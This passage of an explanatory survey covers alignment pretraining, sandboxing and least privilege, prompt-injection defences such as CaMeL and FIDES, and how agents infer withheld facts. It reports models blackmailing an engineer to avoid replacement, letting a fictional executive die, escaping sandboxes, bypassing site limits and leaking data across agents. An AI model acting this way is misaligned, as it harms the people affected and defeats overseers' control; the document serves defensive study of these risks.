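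The good examples did more than teach the model answers to memorise. Tice and colleagues based the added documents on the scenarios in their main set of questions. They wrote none for a second set, taken from a textbook, but misaligned choices fell there too, from 40% to 6%. The documents still had to be about the right kind of situation. Stories about friendly AI companions, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with such a companion added, had much less effect.

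Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model had seen few such choices in training. On personality tests before post-training, it scored worse than the unfiltered model on traits such as psychopathy, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and answered closer to chance. A model that saw bad examples throughout training made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unchanged model, perhaps because familiarity with bad behaviour made it easier to train away. Bad examples added only at the end, however, caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

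Average scores on seven standard tests of other abilities fell slightly, from 49% to 48% with filtering and to between 45% and 47% with good examples. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

An earlier online summary of the work, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reported that harmless further training made models drift back towards their behaviour before post-training. The full paper did not find this after longer training on programming and multiple-choice questions. But none of the models resisted emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. The models trained on good examples were as vulnerable as the rest after learning to give dangerous medical advice or encourage risky investments.

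A model's quiz answers are also weak evidence about a learned goal. They show how the model expects an AI assistant to behave in a described situation, which may not be how the model would act during a long task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on their bad ones and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training.

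On the original quizzes, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, the copy given good examples and the copy given bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy given neither. The three were about the same on average when acting as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating. The researchers at OpenAI suggest that any benefit may have come from making AI behaviour more prominent, whether the examples were good or bad. They did not test removing text about AI, so the evidence on removal still comes from the smaller models.

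Geodesic Research, where Tice and colleagues did their work, now describes the approach as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and studies how to combine it with later training. It reports that leading companies have begun to use such techniques. Young describes a follow-up that also adds documents, this time to confine bad behaviour in a 120-billion-parameter model to a special mode that a marker in the text switches on.

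Tice and colleagues still see a use for removing some text about AI, because detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help it infer when someone is watching. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work, in the hope that models will be less able to do these things and less inclined to try. The results from hazardous biology give some support to the hope that models will be less able, as long as they cannot work out the methods themselves. There is much less support for the hope that they will be less inclined, since in these experiments good examples changed the models' choices far more than missing text did.

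## Sandboxes and access limits on running agents

A developer filters training text once, before anyone uses the model. Sandboxes and access limits apply whenever the model runs, and determine which files, messages and websites it can reach. They matter even for a filtered model, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about the subject removed from their training text when someone gave them a helpful passage. Most sandboxes are meant to stop a model from doing damage, and limit what it can see only as a side effect.

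### Oracles and simulated worlds

Early proposals for containing AI focused on limiting what it could do. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even such a limited system would be considerably challenging to control, because people may act on its answers and so give it large effects. Operators can restrict the possible answers, and an oracle that must choose from a list of 16 transmits at most four bits per answer. But even a one-bit answer can determine whether a company builds a factory. The definition of an oracle doesn't limit its inputs, so it could have read the whole internet.

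*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes almost the opposite arrangement, in which AI agents would act freely, but in a simulated world that contained no knowledge of ours. They would grow up, cooperate and compete there while people outside judged how far they acted for one another's benefit. The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later versions might resemble Minecraft, and eventually a detailed fantasy world with magic in place of technology. The agents would have no words for computation or simulation. Most would never leave the simulated world, and often the only information to come out would be a test score.

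Keeping the agent unaware of the judges would keep the test valid, because the agent would have no reason to behave well for their sake. It also never receives their verdicts, so it cannot learn to please them.

Cannell also expects the agents to stay weak because they know little. Someone with Einstein's talent born in a village in 400 BCE would probably have become a farmer, and Cannell concludes that an agent's training data completely determine what it can do in practice. That goes too far, since AlphaZero became superhuman at its games given only their rules. A simulated world without technology would hide facts about computers from an agent, but a capable one might still work out a lot of mathematics.

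Cannell is more worried about agents becoming religious than about agents escaping. In the final test, an agent that has won great power chooses between keeping it and giving up its own life to bring the other agents back. If the agent expects a god to reward self-sacrifice after death, it may sacrifice itself for selfish reasons. Many human societies have come to believe in judgement after death without any messages from outside the world. Cannell therefore suggests designing worlds whose religions have no final judgement, or whose gods judge people by arbitrary rules unrelated to kindness. Keeping a fact out of the simulation does not stop agents from coming to believe something similar, and the belief affects their behaviour even without evidence.

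Cannell's proposal withholds knowledge of technology from agents but lets them learn about minds, since an agent must learn what others want before it can help them. Kumar and Garrabrant, by contrast, wanted systems that knew little about how people think. The test also provides evidence only about the agent's design. If a developer trained the same design on real-world data, the new agent would learn everything the simulation had left out and might behave differently. Models trained on internet text have already been trained on plenty of material about simulations and sandboxes.

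### Limiting what an agent sees and what it affects

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's security measures as limits on what AI systems "can access or affect". What a system can access and what it can affect are separate choices, although a single measure often changes both.

| Measure | Information the agent loses | Effects the measure prevents |
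|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to a folder | None | Changes to the files |
| A stored copy of the web instead of the live one | Anything published since the copy, and pages missing from it | Posting, buying and filling in forms on real sites |
| No network and no copy | Anything not already on the machine or in the model | Any effect on outside systems |
| Invented customer records in a test | Facts about real customers | Changes to real accounts |
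| No access to a mailbox | The messages in it | Deleting those messages or replying to them |

Giving an agent a stored copy of the web instead of a live connection prevents most of the damage it could do online while removing little of the information it can read. Developers cannot easily get the same result by making a live connection read-only, because requesting a page also sends the website a message, and on some sites opening a link is enough to confirm a subscription.

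Companies usually combine several layers of protection. The innermost is a separate machine, physical or virtual, that runs the agent's commands. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, can run a model's commands in such an environment, separate from the program that conducts the test. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and for software that only processes a model's output, in case the output compromises that software.

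OpenAI has also arranged its network barriers so that compromising one program or service is not enough by itself to open a route to the internet or to the company's other networks.

An agent inside these barriers still needs material to work on. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes providing it as building "an offline world". Besides stored web pages, the company uses simulated versions of the internet, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the…* (2026). The makers of a simulated site choose everything it contains, so they control the agent's inputs much more closely than they could with a stored page, which contains real information up to the date it was copied.

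The last layer is least privilege, the practice of giving each program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that updates a shop's prices needs to read and change the price list, but not the payroll. OpenAI says it has reduced "standing privileges", permissions that stay in force whether or not anyone is using them. When least privilege covers reading as well as writing, it limits the agent's inputs. It is also the natural way to keep passwords from an agent.

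OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened these limits in 2026. In August, OpenAI put more barriers between the internet and its riskier research work. In October, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models with no internet access. OpenAI's decisions followed several containment failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox. Another incident, on September 20, led the company to pause training for the rest of that month.

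OpenAI's November policy covers research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes two further safeguards for research. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff who received a serious alert had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work.

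Ammon News reports that some of the models in the 2026 incidents were looking for answers to their training tasks. An agent rewarded for a correct answer has a reason to find it, and if the answer isn't in the sandbox, getting out can become an intermediate goal. The robot that could not see into aisle 4 went to the end of aisle 3 for the same reason. A designer can weaken this motive by putting everything a task requires inside the sandbox, or by rewarding the agent as much for reporting that the task is impossible as for solving it. With the second method, however, the agent may report that difficult tasks are impossible.

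### Removing an option or removing a reason

The best-known experiments on what a running agent does with sensitive information are Anthropic's 2025 studies of "agentic misalignment", which put language models in fictional companies and gave them access to email. An early version appeared in the company's safety assessment of Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. In that version, some emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair.

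Anthropic then tested 16 models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In the main scenario, the model learned of an executive's affair and threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors unless the company cancelled the model's shutdown. According to *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study*, models from all these developers misbehaved in some of the scenarios. In a more extreme scenario, some models allowed a fictional executive to die. The scenarios left the models no acceptable way to achieve their goals, so the results don't show how often models would do such things in ordinary work.

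The researchers also varied the model's reasons for acting. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's new strategy conflicted with the goal it had given the model. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that either reason alone was enough to cause harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved ethically. Instructions such as "do not blackmail" made harmful behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

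A simple calculation separates the possible remedies. Suppose an agent gains V by stopping the company's plan, blackmail succeeds with probability p, and the agent loses c by resorting to blackmail, perhaps because its training or instructions count against it. Blackmail is then worthwhile if

p·V > c.

Hiding the affair removes the option of blackmail by reducing p to zero, because the agent has nothing to threaten anyone with. The agent still has a reason to stop the plan, so it may look for another secret or try something other than blackmail. If no threat or conflict exists, V is zero, and the agent has no reason to use any of its options, even if it knows about the affair. An instruction not to blackmail raises c, but this will not be enough if the agent has much to gain.

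An agent may have two reasons for blackmail, its replacement and a conflict over strategy, and a filter must deal with both. Suppose each reason adds 10 points to V, blackmail works half the time and c is 3. An agent with both reasons expects to gain 10 points from blackmail before subtracting c. Hiding the replacement lowers that gain to 5, which is still more than c, so the agent will choose blackmail unless the filter also hides the conflict.

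Language models may not weigh their choices in this way. DLA Piper notes that the models wrote out reasoning in which they weighed the stakes and acknowledged that they were acting unethically. This is some evidence that they do, but the written reasoning may not fully explain the behaviour. The models might also have been continuing a story in which blackmail seemed the obvious next step. If so, an email about an affair would matter partly because it suggested the plot, and removing it could prevent more than blackmail because the agent's input would no longer resemble the start of a thriller. A separate problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested.

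The experiment also cannot distinguish a threat that doesn't exist from one the agent hasn't heard about, since the agent would read the same emails in both cases. The difference matters in a real company, where a calendar entry or a careless reply could reveal a hidden plan to replace the agent. Hiding the plan doesn't change whether the agent cares about being replaced, and an agent that does care may behave differently as soon as it finds out. Training an agent not to mind being replaced would be safer, because it would not depend on keeping the plan secret.

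Least privilege can remove both an agent's option to act harmfully and its reason to do so, without deceiving it. An agent that processes invoices doesn't need to read an executive's private messages or the minutes of a meeting about which AI system to buy. Least privilege is harder to apply to an assistant that manages the executive's email, because it has to read the messages. A filter that removed everything personal would also remove much of what the assistant has to answer.

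The 16 models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often current models would resort to blackmail. The 2026 incidents involved a different kind of misbehaviour, in which models got round restrictions while pursuing their assigned tasks. These incidents show that newer models may treat an access limit as an obstacle to their task and try to get round it even when nothing threatens them.

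### What the limits cost

How much an agent loses by using a stored copy depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. If a shop has a 1% chance of changing a price on any given day, a 30-day-old copy of its website has a 74% chance of showing the current price. After 180 days the chance is 16%. An agent loses almost nothing by proving a theorem from old textbooks, but it can't book a flight with only a stored copy. Good's theorem implies that an ideal agent never expects to gain from the older copy, so using it has to be justified by the damage it prevents.

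Limiting what an agent can read can also cause damage if the agent can still act. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space by deleting old folders, and another team's programs still use ten of the 200 folders. The agent gains 1 point for each unused folder it deletes and loses 10 for each used one. If it can read the usage records, it deletes only the 190 unused folders and earns 190 points. If an access policy hides the records, the agent can't tell the folders apart. Deleting everything earns 190 − 100 = 90 points, which is better than deleting nothing, so it breaks the other team's programs even though its objective penalizes that harm. If each mistake lost 30 points instead, the agent would delete nothing and free no space.

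Read-only access to the records would solve this problem without letting the agent change anything else. A rule that moves folders to a store where people can recover them would also solve it. Read-only access is impossible under policies that treat reading and writing as one permission.

Hiding plans from an agent has a similar drawback. An agent told that it will stop running at five o'clock can finish what it is doing and leave notes for its replacement. If the company conceals the shutdown to prevent resistance, the agent may begin a long data transfer at ten to five and leave it half done.

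For the companies themselves, the main burdens so far have been delays and extra computing. OpenAI reports that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, and in August many research jobs were still waiting to move to the more secure environments. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted in October that the safety benefits would justify one company alone cutting its data centres off from the internet. He said researchers would practically have to work inside the buildings, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI adopted offline training the same month, but that is less drastic than disconnecting everyone who works on the training runs.

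Offline training may also affect what a model learns. On a stored copy of the web, pages never change and submitting an order form leads to no delivery. A model trained only there could learn that submitting forms is harmless, and customers may later use it on the live web. Simulated sites can reduce this risk if they respond realistically and the training penalises careless orders, but their makers have to anticipate which actions would do harm on a real site and simulate the consequences.

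## Keeping untrusted text away from the part of an agent that decides

An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers. Some of these messages contain prompt injections, which are text placed in an agent's inputs to make it follow instructions that its user did not give. Network isolation and least privilege limit which files and websites the assistant can reach, but they offer little protection against a message it has to read to do its job.

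### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page as a single stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, blames prompt injection on this mixing. Developers can mark where the untrusted text begins, but there is no known way to make a model reliably follow instructions in the trusted part and treat the rest only as data.

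Good's theorem implies that reading a stranger's message should never hurt an ideal agent if reading it takes no time or effort. Such an agent would treat a planted instruction as evidence of what the stranger wants and keep serving its user. A language model may instead treat the stranger's wish as its user's. If its learned goal is to follow the instructions it receives, that goal need not have changed. The planted text changes whose aims the agent serves for as long as the text stays in its context or memory.

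An attacker can also succeed without giving any instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains the attacker's account number, the agent can follow its user's plan exactly and still pay the wrong person. A defence therefore has to protect both the agent's plan and the data that goes into it.

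### The two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. A planner takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a reader, which has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller connects the two. It carries out the planner's steps and stores each result under a label, and the planner sees only the label.

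Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the report to the address in Bob's note.

1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the note. The controller stores the text as NOTE and reports only that NOTE now exists.
2. The planner asks for the email address in NOTE. The controller passes the text to the reader and stores the reader's answer as ADDRESS.
3. The planner tells the controller to fetch the report, which the controller stores as REPORT.
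4. The planner tells the controller to send REPORT to ADDRESS. The controller fills in the two values and sends the email.

| Component | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request, the list of tools, and the labels NOTE, ADDRESS and REPORT | Choose the steps |
| Reader | The text of the note and a question about it | Return an answer |
| Controller | All the values, which it copies without interpreting | Carry out the planner's steps |

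If an attacker has added text to the note, only the reader interprets it. The reader may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the controller will then send the report there. But the attacker cannot make the assistant delete files or search the mailbox, because the planner chooses the assistant's actions without seeing the note.

The pattern also does little to protect the user from misleading text. If the user asks for a summary of an email, text planted in the email can make the reader write a false summary, which the controller will display. Willison warns that such a summary might persuade the user to copy private data to an attacker's website.

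### Tracking where each value came from

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out the problem with the address and built a system called CaMeL to deal with it. As Willison explains, CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a short program before any tool runs. A special interpreter then runs the program and records which values each new value depends on. Since ADDRESS came from NOTE, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too. Before sending the report, it checks a rule, for example that the recipient must be on a list of trusted addresses. If the address isn't on the list, the system can prompt the user to approve it.

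The check can show that an address is acceptable but not that it is Bob's. If the list contains everyone in the company, an attacker can still redirect the report to another employee. If Bob has just changed his address, the rule will block a legitimate email. Someone also has to write and update these rules, and users who receive too many approval requests may start approving everything.

CaMeL's rules are a form of information-flow control, an older technique from computer security that labels data and blocks actions that depend on data with the wrong labels. FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses two labels. One records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data, and the other lists who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data is untrusted if any of them is, and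 only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

FIDES applies two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. In the example, the decision to send the report is trusted because the planner has read only the user's request. If only Bob and Cara may read the report, the second rule blocks the attacker's address. A designer could also require the address to come from a trusted source, but that would block the user's request even when the note was genuine.

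CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses each step after the previous one finishes. The FIDES planner can also read a hidden value. If that value is untrusted, all the planner's later decisions count as untrusted too, so the first rule bars it from further consequential actions.

These rules control where the agent copies data, but the agent's choices can also reveal information. If an agent posts a public message only when a secret file contains a certain name, anyone who sees the message learns that the name is there. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such leaks can be made efficient, so they are not necessarily small.

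### How much a restricted reply can carry

A planner that reads nothing from outside cannot respond to what the agent finds. One compromise is to let it read only replies chosen from a short list. A reply chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice among eight options at most 3. Free text of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 3,300 bits, more than enough for a new set of instructions.

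Willison's original pattern allowed a reply if the controller checked that it was one of the permitted options. Costa and colleagues add the type of reply to the label, so a rule can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while rejecting free text. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of the latest three emails asks for a meeting. The reader answers yes or no, and the planner sees the answer. If it is yes, the planner asks the reader to extract the date and time into a hidden value, which goes straight to the calendar. An attacker can cause an unwanted event but can't use the yes or no to instruct the planner to do something else.

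A one-bit reply can still have large effects. An attacker who controls the answer to "Does this email ask for a meeting?" can clutter a calendar, but one who controls the answer to "Has the manager approved this payment?" may be able to make the company pay a false invoice for $50,000. A designer should therefore take the manager's approval from a source that outsiders cannot write to.

Repeated questions about the same document also let more information through. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry 20 bits, enough to single out one of about a million options. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a way to avoid this when an agent has to search many files. As Willison describes it, a separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant. With 1,000 files, up to 1,000 bits reach the rest of the system, but an attacker who has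 written one file controls only the bit that decides whether that file is included.

### Attack success and completed tasks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat systems. The tests measure how often planted text achieves the attacker's goal and how often the agent completes the user's task.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues published results in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* for a version in which one agent coordinates several specialised ones. They ran 949 attacks on each model with each defence. The second column below gives the share of tasks completed with no attack and no defence, and the others give the share of attacks that succeeded.

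| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, CaMeL in each agent | Attacks, CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded all exploited the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague. The coordinating agent obtained the data from one agent and put the summary into its request to a second agent, which handled messages. The second agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, including an instruction that someone had planted in the database. As a result, the second agent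 also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can include the results of an untrusted tool in their requests to one another, untrusted text can shape a plan in at least one task. Their extension sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

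The defences are much worse at preserving the agent's usefulness. On a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Extending CaMeL across agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points overall, but by less than one point for those two models.

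Other 2026 tests on AgentDojo itself found larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. Girrens and Wang tested a planner that, like CaMeL's, fixes its plan before any tool runs. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, the planner completed 53% of the tasks, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding strict label checks stopped the remaining attacks but reduced completion to 29%.

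Most of these tests use the same planted text against every defence, which can make a weak defence look strong. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised the text after seeing which attempts succeeded. One filter designed to recognise planted instructions stopped every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, because its planner never reads the planted text and so isn't affected by rewording. It also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

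### Why the agent loses tasks

Some tasks are impossible for a planner that cannot read what the agent finds. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the right steps depend on what is on the list. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of steps would work for all possible file contents. They classify about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5% of its office tasks. With its rules switched on, FIDES using GPT-4o completed 59% of the office tasks, compared with 75% for an undefended agent. In banking, it completed 53%, compared with 99% for the undefended agent.

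A fixed plan can include branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder; otherwise file it". The planner must write every branch in advance, so an unforeseen item, such as a request to dispute the invoice, has no branch. Planted text can still influence which branch the program takes.

Label checks block some tasks even when the plan is correct. To pay a bill, an agent has to take the amount and account number from the bill itself, which is untrusted because it comes from outside. A rule that payments may depend only on trusted data will block the payment even if nobody has tampered with the bill. In Girrens and Wang's tests, the checks rejected about half of all plans, mostly for reasons like this.

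A third, more practical difficulty is that CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to be given the format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Stronger models handle hidden values better, which may explain why they lose fewer tasks, but they still can't complete tasks that require the planner to read something it isn't allowed to read.

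Hiding text can also lead an agent to rely on a proxy. One AgentDojo task is to change the user's bank password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which outsiders can write, but showed the amounts. GPT-4o treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the payment could have been legitimate, such as rent.

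An agent can complete many of the lost tasks by asking the user for approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia that takes the rules into account when it plans. If it needs to read a ten-item to-do list in an email, it can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is more convenient, but a user who overlooks a planted item approves it along with the rest.

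Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these defences, because a careful company would not let an undefended agent take consequential actions without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every such action completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks without asking, compared with 50% for FIDES and 59% for Prudentia.

Hiding untrusted text improved results on another benchmark, where agents comment or vote on forum posts that contain planted instructions. With o4-mini on a simulated Reddit, Prudentia completed 64% of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 36% because the planted instructions often distracted it. The tasks didn't require reading the posts, so hiding the text removed nothing the agent needed.

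### Training models to ignore planted instructions

The main alternative is to let the model read everything and train it to ignore instructions from the wrong source. This leaves the agent free to change its plan when it finds something unexpected, and nobody has to label data or write rules. Such training may already explain why undefended GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, and why Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%.

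Training can have side effects. Claude Fable 5 refused many of the harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. *SecOPD* (2026), which describes one such training method, examined 46 maths problems that a model solved before the training but got wrong afterwards. Only four of the mistakes came from faulty reasoning, while in 20 cases the model's final answer switched to an unrelated problem.

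The more serious objection is that training lowers the success rate of attacks without guaranteeing a maximum. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), OpenAI's automated attack-testing system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences, despite that model's perfect score above. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

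Keeping untrusted text from the planner gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's skill, as long as the labels and rules are correct and the user and the tools are trustworthy. It is the better choice for an agent that can move money or publish software and whose tasks follow predictable steps. Training suits an assistant that has to respond to whatever it reads and can do little damage. The two also work together, since separating the planner from the reader does not stop the reader from returning a false address or summary, and a well-trained reader is less likely to do so.

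Requests that leave the choice of action to an outside document are the hardest for both. For example, if an attacker adds an entry to a to-do list, it does not have to look like an instruction to the model, because the user has already asked the agent to do whatever the list contains. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the filter that had stopped every standard attack let through more than half of the revised attacks on such requests, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything.

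## How an agent works out what was withheld

When FIDES hid the descriptions of bank transactions, GPT-4o judged the transactions by their amounts. It used the amounts as a proxy, a variable that correlates with another and can stand in for it. In Pong, the opponent's paddle was a proxy for the ball. Most facts have several proxies, so when a designer deletes one variable from an agent's inputs, the agent may be able to reconstruct the missing fact from the others.

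### Many weak hints

Suppose aisle 4 is equally likely to be blocked or clear, and the warehouse robot cannot see which. It can still see 101 other things that depend slightly on the answer, such as the length of the queue in aisle 3 and how late other robots arrive. Each hint points to the right answer 60% of the time. One hint provides only 0.029 bits of information about aisle 4, so a designer who checked them one by one might reasonably leave them all visible.

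If the hints err independently, the robot can follow the majority. The number of correct hints averages 101 × 0.6 = 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer hints are correct, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the vote is right about 98% of the time. With half of the hints removed, the majority of the remaining 51 is still right 93% of the time. Even with 90 removed, the majority of the remaining 11 is right 75% of the time.

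Combining hints helps less if they tend to be wrong at the same time. If all 101 repeat the same rumour, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single hint. If they come from five independent sources, with about 20 copies of each, it is right 68% of the time. When the errors of any two hints have a correlation of ρ, the average of n hints is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the robot's 101 hints are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more hints cannot raise that number above ten.

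A filter that examines one input at a time can also miss inputs that are informative only together. For example, a single fair coin toss doesn't reveal whether two tosses match, so the filter could let each toss through and the agent could then compare them.

### Personal details in ordinary text

According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues. Suppose a writer lives in one of 1,024 equally likely towns, so identifying the town takes ten bits. A remark about the heat in January, a local word for a bread roll and a complaint about the trams might each rule out three quarters of the remaining towns. Each remark would then provide two bits, so five such remarks would identify the town even if a filter had deleted its name.

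Removing information from the current text may not be enough if the agent remembers earlier conversations. *Hidden Risks of Jev* cites experiments in which researchers recovered private information from an agent's memory just by querying the agent. It also cites work on how an agent's learned skills can retain sensitive details from past interactions.

### Facts scattered through training data

Filtering training text removes the documents that state a fact but may leave others that imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact by combining such documents. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos random labels, such as City 50337. They trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples about the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known city at least 2,000 km away. They added noise to the distances so that the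 model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. No example revealed which city a label stood for.

After training, the researchers asked questions such as which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. They repeated the experiment with ten copies of the model, each trained with different labels. The copies consistently answered correctly more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses, without writing out any reasoning or having any training examples in the prompt. In other tasks, models trained only on single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

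In one sense, the cities' identities had not been withheld, because the model could work them out from the distances. Exact distances to three known places normally fix a point on the globe, and thousands of noisy ones are more than enough. The model also knew from its original training where Paris was and what people eat there.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and it did worse than GPT-4 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. It did even worse when they put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training it on them, although they did not let it reason step by step.

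Those models are now several generations old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the work to models that use facts from earlier training to make sense of later examples. It cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe the behaviour they were being trained to display, and experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. An agent that can weight its hints by their reliability will do better than one that takes a simple majority vote.

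These results are compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, in which models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on the missing subject. How well a filter works depends on how much the remaining documents imply about that subject and how well the model can combine them, and those models had only 6.9 billion parameters.

### Limiting what an agent can compute

An agent may also work out a hidden fact by thinking about what it already knows. *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, 2016) tries to define how much an agent learns this way. The definition uses a program that assigns probabilities to the results of computations it has not run. A computation X is informative about another computation Y if adding X's result to the results the program already has changes its probabilities for Y.

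For example, let X and Y be two difficult, unrelated computations that each produce 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 when exactly one of them produces 1. The program initially assigns a probability of one half to Z being 1. By Shannon's measure, learning Y gives no information about Z. But once the program has Y, it can spend all its effort on X, and it might reach 80% confidence in a value for Z.

A designer could try to use this definition to keep an agent from modelling people while letting it think freely about everything else. In a toy version, a person in a closed room approves or rejects plans, and might approve only those that clearly describe a cure for cancer.

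1. The agent asks an overseer program for permission to run a computation X.
2. The overseer, which predicts at least as well as the agent, estimates how much X's result would improve its own predictions of the person's responses.
3. If the improvement is small, the system runs X and adds the result to K. Otherwise the overseer vetoes X.
4. The agent eventually uses K to write a plan, which the person reads.

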